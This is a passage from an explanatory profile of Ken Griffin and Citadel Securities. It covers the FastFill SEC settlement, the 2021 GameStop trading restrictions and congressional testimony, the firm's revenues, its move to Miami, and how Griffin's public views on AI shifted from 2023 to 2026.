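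The algorithms handled about 0.6 percent of the unit's orders. A commentary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2017) questioned whether the practice was very lucrative, citing an industry study in which the two kinds of feed agreed for all but 23 seconds of the trading day. FastFill helped many larger orders by filling them completely at one price when the market displayed too few shares, but smaller orders often did worse. As part of the settlement, the company had to give up $5.2 million in profits, roughly $1.50 for each order the two algorithms handled. All of the money went to the Treasury.

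The harm to any one customer was tiny, but a customer who expected $10.01 and got $10.009 had no way of knowing that $10.00 had been available. The SEC's order came seven years after the practice stopped. In 2023 Citadel Securities paid another $7 million to settle charges that a coding error had mislabeled millions of sell orders over five years.

### GameStop and the 2021 testimony

Small investors who followed online forums drove GameStop's share price from $43 on January 21, 2021, to $380 on January 27, by the figures in Branch's opinion. Melvin Capital, a hedge fund that had shorted the stock, lost heavily. On January 25, Melvin announced a rescue in which Citadel put in $2 billion and the investment firm Point72 about $750 million, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC GameStop report backs Gensler push to toughen rules*.

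On January 28 Robinhood stopped its customers from buying GameStop and several other popular shares, though they could still sell. GameStop fell 44 percent in a day. Many customers concluded that Griffin had arranged the ban. His hedge fund had just invested in a fund that was losing money on GameStop, his market maker was one of Robinhood's main sources of revenue, and a ban on buying could only help people who had bet against the stock.

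Robinhood blamed the clearinghouse for its decision to stop purchases. US trades then took two days to settle, and the clearinghouse required more collateral from brokers whose customers had bought large amounts of a stock that might collapse before they paid. At about 5:11 a.m. on January 28, the clearinghouse told Robinhood that its deposit was around $3 billion short. Stopping purchases would keep the requirement from growing, but stopping sales would not help. Robinhood raised about $3.4 billion in new capital over the following days.

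Griffin testified by video before the House Financial Services Committee on February 18. He said "we had no role in Robinhood's decision to limit trading" and that he had learned of it only after the public announcement. The Chicago Tribune reported that committee chair Maxine Waters pressed Robinhood's chief executive, Vlad Tenev, on the broker's ties to Citadel Securities, which she considered a conflict of interest. Tenev denied that anyone had pressured him.

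Griffin also used the hearing to promote his company. He said that Citadel Securities had traded 7.4 billion shares for retail investors on January 27, more than the whole US stock market traded on an average day in 2019. He added that no other major market maker had kept quoting throughout the week. He asked Congress to shorten settlement from two days to one, which would reduce the collateral brokers need. US markets made that change in May 2024.

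SEC staff published their report in October 2021. They attributed the weeks-long rise mainly to investors' enthusiasm, rather than to short sellers buying back shares, according to Fortune (2021). Axios' *SEC debunks conspiracy theories about meme stock mania* (2021) noted that the staff found no evidence of hedge funds shorting shares they had not borrowed. The staff did not call for specific new rules, but Markets Media's *SEC Reports on GameStop* lists payment for order flow and trading by wholesalers among the subjects they wanted studied.

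Investors who had sold at the lower prices sued Robinhood and Citadel Securities for conspiring to restrict trading. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida dismissed the third version of their complaint in 2022, finding that little had changed from the second. It held that a financial motive did not make a secret agreement plausible, and that the investors had not shown harm to competition in the markets their complaint named. The appeals court upheld the dismissal in June 2024 solely because the investors had not shown that harm. *Game Stopped* (Inside Class Actions, 2024) explains that the investors' losses on the shares were not a loss of competition among brokers' apps or among market makers.

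The appeals court assumed, without deciding, that the investors had plausibly alleged a conspiracy, and ruled that their claim failed anyway, so it did not clear Griffin of collusion. The better evidence in his favor is the clearinghouse's demand and the fact that at least eight other major brokerages restricted purchases of some of these shares on the same day. A collateral shortage explains both without any involvement by Citadel.

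### Outside investors and record revenue

In January 2022, a year after the surge in GameStop's stock, Citadel Securities took its first outside investment. The venture capital firm Sequoia and the cryptocurrency investor Paradigm invested $1.15 billion for roughly 5 percent of the company, valuing it at about $22 billion.

The company's share of all US stock trading has grown, but its retail share has hardly changed. Around the start of 2017 it handled 17 percent of the total and 37 percent of the retail market, according to *Equities flow market-maker of the year*. On its *Equities* page, Citadel Securities now claims more than 23 percent of the total. It put its retail share at about 40 percent of orders in 2021, and recent reports put it at more than a third. The company's growth must have come mostly from elsewhere, such as busier markets and newer businesses in bonds and interest-rate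 swaps. Even in 2015, retail stock orders brought in only about a tenth of its revenue.

Citadel Securities is private, so the figures below come mostly from unnamed people who spoke to reporters. EBITDA is profit before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization.

| Period | Trading revenue | Reported profit |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $9.7 billion | $4.2 billion net, $5.2 billion EBITDA |
| 2025 | $12.2 billion | about $6.5 billion EBITDA |
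| First quarter of 2026 | about $4.3 billion | about $1.9 billion net |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $7.3 billion | $3.3 billion net |
| Third quarter of 2026 | over $3.4 billion | – |

The annual figures are from Hedgeweek's *Griffin's Citadel Securities reports record $9.7bn trading revenue* and Bloomberg's *Citadel Securities Nets Record $12 Billion Trading Haul* (2026). Hedgeweek's *Citadel Securities reports record trading revenues* covers the first quarter of 2026, its *Citadel Securities posts record $7.3bn trading revenue* covers the second, and 星島日報's *城堡證券淨交易收入 前三季超過150億元* (2026) covers the third. Net income for the first half of 2026 was almost a quarter of the company's valuation in the 2022 deal.

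Citadel Securities' revenue more than tripled in the second quarter from a year earlier, as war in the Middle East and shifting bets on AI moved prices, then fell by more than half in the third. The firm brings in less revenue than its rival Jane Street, which made $39.6 billion in 2025, according to Hedgeweek's *Jane Street outpaces rivals with record $40bn trading haul*. Jane Street had passed that figure by mid-August 2026, despite losing an estimated $15 billion in July.

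## Moving to Miami, and why his remarks on AI are heard

Griffin ran both companies from Chicago until June 2022, when he announced that their headquarters would move to Miami. He called Miami a growing place to do business and criticized crime and public policy in Chicago. The companies had about 1,000 employees there at the time. They planned to move people over several years and keep a Chicago office.

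### Why he left Chicago

Griffin explained the decision in the Milken Institute's *Conversation with Citadel's Ken Griffin* (2026). He said that the ground floor of his apartment building had 25 bullet holes, that someone had tried to carjack his security driver outside the front door, and that there had probably been five homicides within 500 yards. Someone stabbed one of his colleagues, and an arsonist burned down another's house. Job candidates asked whether their families would be safe in Chicago, and he felt he couldn't promise that they would be.

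That is a serious problem for a company that depends on hiring, though Griffin gave no figures for lost recruits. Crime in Chicago had risen, and the city's roughly 800 homicides in 2021 were the most in 25 years. Griffin explained the crime in more political terms, blaming Governor JB Pritzker, Mayor Lori Lightfoot and the current mayor, who took office almost a year after Griffin announced the move. But he praised Rahm Emanuel, an earlier Democratic mayor. He also said that a program he had helped fund, which forecast where crimes would occur and sent police there in advance, had halved the murder rate in one neighborhood in under two years.

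Others pointed to taxes, which may have helped Griffin choose Miami over New York but don't explain why he left Chicago when he did. Illinois taxes personal income at 4.95 percent and Florida has no income tax, so a person with $1 billion of taxable income could save about $50 million a year by moving. But the Illinois rate had not changed since 2017, and Griffin said he had been choosing between Miami and New York, where top earners pay far more tax than in Illinois.

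His political defeat fits the timing better. In 2020 Griffin spent more than $50 million to oppose a constitutional amendment, backed by Pritzker, that would have allowed higher tax rates on high incomes, and voters rejected the amendment. But in 2022 he gave $50 million to Richard Irvin, a Republican candidate for governor who was already trailing in the polls when Griffin announced the move and finished third in the primary five days later. Griffin said that life in Chicago under Pritzker felt "like being a salmon swimming upstream to die." He blames Pritzker for the crime, so he may not see politics and safety as separate reasons.

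### The quarrel with New York's mayor

Griffin bought a waterfront site for the Miami headquarters in 2022 for $363 million. In January 2026 he and a local developer, Goldman Properties, agreed to spend at least $180 million on an office building in the city's Wynwood district. Citadel was also due to be the main tenant of a 1,414-foot tower at 350 Park Avenue in Manhattan. *Ken Griffin Threatened to Walk Away From NYC* (Tiarsmith, 2026) puts the cost of that project at $4.5 billion.

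On April 15, 2026, New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, stood outside Griffin's $238 million penthouse and filmed a video proposing a tax on second homes worth more than $5 million. Griffin called the video creepy and a personal attack. He told the Milken audience that it frightened him because a gunman had killed the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare a few blocks from Griffin's home. He pointed out that he and Citadel's employees had paid $2.3 billion in city and state taxes.

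Gerald Beeson, Citadel's chief operating officer, signaled that the firm might abandon the Park Avenue project. In May Griffin said that the project was still under discussion and that Citadel had enlarged its planned Miami tower. By June 2 he sounded calmer. He told an audience at Goldman Sachs that the mayor would be there for a few years, but "we intend to be here for decades," according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Ken Griffin says everyone is misinterpreting the AI revolution*. Demolition at the Park Avenue site was under way in July, and by mid-August Citadel and the developer Vornado were close to getting a $3.3 billion construction loan.

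Griffin therefore stayed in New York, although Miami got a bigger building. His remarks in the spring poorly predicted what Citadel did in the summer, and it is hard to tell whether he seriously considered leaving or was putting pressure on the city.

### Political and charitable giving

Griffin has given hundreds of millions of dollars to political candidates and causes, mostly Republican or conservative. The recipients included four Republican members of the House committee that questioned him about GameStop in 2021. His charitable gifts total more than $2 billion. He gave Harvard $150 million in 2014, mainly for financial aid, and another $300 million in 2023. The University of Chicago's economics department and Chicago's Museum of Science and Industry each received $125 million and now bear his name. New York's Museum of Modern Art received $40 million. He gave $1 million to the Obama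 Foundation in 2017 and $130 million to Chicago nonprofits when he left the city.

### Why his views on AI get attention

People listen to Griffin's remarks on AI partly because Citadel has made more money for its investors than any other hedge fund firm. He does not develop AI models, but his companies use AI and trade the shares of companies that build or supply it, including those in the portfolio Citadel bought from Situational Awareness.

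He also speaks often at events that financial reporters follow closely. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he took part in several sessions and gave Bloomberg TV a half-hour interview, according to Citadel Securities' *Citadel Founder and CEO Ken Griffin Speaks at 2026 World Economic Forum* (2026). Digital Today noted that Elon Musk shared a clip after Griffin spoke at Stanford in May. Sharing like this can bring a single word from a long conversation to a wide audience, usually without the question that prompted it.

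### His doubts from 2023 to January 2026

In June 2023, about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Griffin told Citadel's interns that AI developers were making a "terrible mistake" by exaggerating what the technology would do in the near term. He thought professions that need accuracy, including finance and law, were fairly safe because the models made too many errors. He was more worried about programmers, saying "the days of 'I'm a good programmer' are becoming numbered" (Shin, 2023, *the A.I. community is making a terrible mistake*). Citadel was negotiating a companywide ChatGPT license at the time.

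A year later he told the next class of interns that he didn't expect the models to become more valuable within three years than the graduates he was hiring. *Ken Griffin is hitting pause on the AI hype* (Hetzner, 2024) reported that he compared the models to self-driving cars, which struggled in situations missing from their training data. Griffin may well have believed this, but he also wanted to keep the young people he was speaking to.

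In October 2025, Griffin told a conference in New York that generative AI made people more productive, but "for uncovering alpha it just falls short." Alpha is the return beyond what the market would pay for taking the same risks, and Citadel's clients pay the firm to find it. The event was closed to the press, and the quotation comes from attendees who spoke to Bloomberg for *Griffin Says GenAI Fails to Help Hedge Funds Beat Markets* (2025).

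The Davos remark followed on January 21, 2026. (Reuters' *Citadel CEO Griffin says US has 'frayed' relationship with European allies* (2026) supports that date, though some later articles give January 22.) An interviewer asked Griffin whether he agreed with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years. Griffin answered that the talk was hype, "of course." US data center spending was heading for $500 billion that year, and he didn't think anyone could raise that much without promising to change the world.

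In Business Insider's *Citadel's CEO on the AI boom* (2026), Griffin described an AI-generated report that looked insightful at the top and turned into "garbage" further down. He said in the same conversation that AI would transform call centers and software development. Articles that quote him as calling AI garbage misrepresent his complaint about shallow work as a judgment of the whole technology.

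### What changed his mind

In May 2026 Griffin told students at Stanford's business school that he had gone home one Friday "fairly depressed" about how much AI would change society. AI agents, which plan and carry out a task in many steps, were finishing work in hours or days that had taken people with master's degrees and PhDs weeks or months. By contrast, he put the productivity gain in software engineering at only 15 to 25 percent, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Billionaire Ken Griffin used to dismiss AI as ‘garbage.’*

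He described the case behind this in June, in Goldman Sachs' *Citadel's Ken Griffin on AI, US-China Tensions, and US Data Centers* (2026). Citadel's researchers read academic finance papers for patterns they can trade on. They might read, for example, that companies that buy back their own shares go on to beat the market. A researcher first rebuilds the analysis to check the published numbers, then tests the pattern out of sample, on data that wasn't in the paper, because a pattern that appears only in the original data is probably a coincidence.

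This takes a person six to eight weeks per paper. One of Griffin's colleagues built an agent that did all of it in two to three hours on average. Assuming a 40-hour week, that is roughly 80 to 160 times as fast.

The example is strong evidence that AI can do skilled research work, and it doesn't depend on a forecast. The task suits an AI agent unusually well because the paper contains the method and the published results to check against. Griffin didn't give an error rate or say how many of the tested ideas had made money. Rival funds can read the same papers and build similar agents, so the time saved may not give Citadel a lasting advantage. His remark about alpha in October 2025 and his alarm the following May can therefore both be right.

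The case counts against his earlier forecasts. In 2023 he expected the need for accuracy to protect finance from AI while programmers suffered, but inside Citadel, AI changed financial research more than programming. His 2024 forecast also looked doubtful within two years, though Citadel still wanted the graduates.

### The entrepreneurial boom and the bubble

Griffin predicted a "golden age of entrepreneurial activity" on June 2, 2026, in the same conversation in which he explained the depressing Friday. The prediction is usually dated to July because Goldman Sachs published the interview on July 9. He said AI threatened some highly skilled jobs but was also wearing away the lasting competitive advantages that protect established companies from new ones.

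Griffin's evidence for the boom was thin. He cited a friend of a friend who ran a startup with AI agents and a few people instead of the usual 30 or 40. He also said computing power had become so expensive that large market makers were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on it, and that businesses with low profit margins would not be able to afford the increase. This weakens his case, because if it continues, the cost of AI may protect some rich companies from the startups he expects to challenge them.

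On October 20, 2026, at Citadel's Future of Global Markets conference in New York, Griffin said that AI was "almost certainly" in a bubble. He was referring to what investors were paying and to companies' "very uneven" success at getting value from AI models. Customers were looking more closely at their bills from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hedgeweek's *Citadel’s Ken Griffin warns AI is ‘almost certainly’ in a bubble*.

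This was compatible with his enthusiasm in June, because an investor can be right that prices are too high and still lose out by selling the wrong stock. "Any radical transformation of our economy is generally intertwined with a bubble," he said in TechSpot's *Citadel's Ken Griffin says investors are "almost certainly" in an AI bubble* (2026). He added that the companies that survive go on to lead their markets for decades. His example was the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, and he wished he had kept his Amazon stock.

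### How much weight the remarks deserve

Griffin is most reliable on what happens inside Citadel. He can see how long a research task takes and whether the result is good enough to trade on. Citadel and Citadel Securities have both used machine learning for about a decade, which gives him a basis for comparison. Citadel Securities uses newer models to price securities and manage risk.

He knows less about other companies, and some of his evidence is old. At the Milken conference in May, he said that he had asked a group of chief executives how AI was transforming their businesses and heard six or seven impressive stories, all of which involved older technology and not AI. At Goldman Sachs in June, he told a very similar story, with four or five examples, about a dinner that he said took place about two years earlier. If both stories describe the same occasion, it happened in about 2024 and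 is weak evidence of how companies were using AI in 2026.

Griffin's remark about a bubble is partly an observation and partly a forecast. He sees prices and trading all day, but whether AI shares are overpriced depends on profits that companies have not yet earned. He didn't say when prices would fall or which shares were most overvalued, so an investor could do little with the warning.

Griffin has no special view of the future job market, but he expects AI to create jobs nobody has thought of yet, as earlier technology did for web and video game designers. He worries about people whose skills are hard to transfer and often mentions translators, whose work he says AI has largely eliminated. According to 赵 in *对冲基金界乔丹*, he complained in October that Americans talk about retraining such people but do nothing.

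In his first known forecast about technology and jobs, Griffin told the Sun-Sentinel, a Florida newspaper, in 1986, the year he started at Harvard, that the job market for computer programmers would shrink significantly over the next decade. It grew instead, as personal computers and then the web increased demand for software. The number of workers US statisticians classify narrowly as "computer programmers" did fall after 2000, but the number of software developers rose by much more.

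Griffin's mistake as a teenager is interesting mainly because he now makes the argument he missed then. It is little reason to dismiss what he says 40 years later. He told Goldman Sachs that the research agent had not led to any job cuts at Citadel, because talented people who work faster can take on more problems. That reasoning may not hold for a company with a fixed amount of work, such as a translation agency.

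Citadel's quantitative investing group has about 180 people and plans to grow by at least 10 percent over the coming year, partly by recruiting from AI laboratories such as Google DeepMind. Navneet Arora, who runs the group, said that AI changes the skills it needs rather than removing the need for people, according to Hedgeweek's *Citadel targets AI researchers in quant team expansion push*. Citadel gave every equity researcher an AI assistant in late 2025, but Griffin warned against outsourcing human judgment. He said in October that the firm's advantage still comes from its researchers' creativity, originality and analysis. The hiring supports this view, though Griffin also has a commercial reason to express it, since clients pay Citadel high fees for its people's judgment.

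His other financial interests are harder to determine. Benzinga's *Ken Griffin To Wall Street* called the AI chipmaker Nvidia his top stock in October 2025. Rankings like this usually come from quarterly filings that leave out short positions, so they don't show whether Citadel would gain or lose if the shares fell. Citadel can also change its positions within days. Readers therefore cannot assume that Griffin was promoting shares he owned in June or criticizing shares he had shorted in October.

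Griffin has said little in public about the risk of AI systems escaping human control or helping people cause mass harm. He raised neither subject in the long Milken and Goldman Sachs conversations. He argued for building data centers in the United States and warned that losing access to Taiwan's chips would cause an economic depression. At Milken he repeated his son's description of AI as the Manhattan Project of his generation, but he was making a point about educating gifted children. He was talking about work and society when he said he was depressed, and about share prices when he called AI a bubble, so neither remark shows what he thinks about the dangers of advanced AI.
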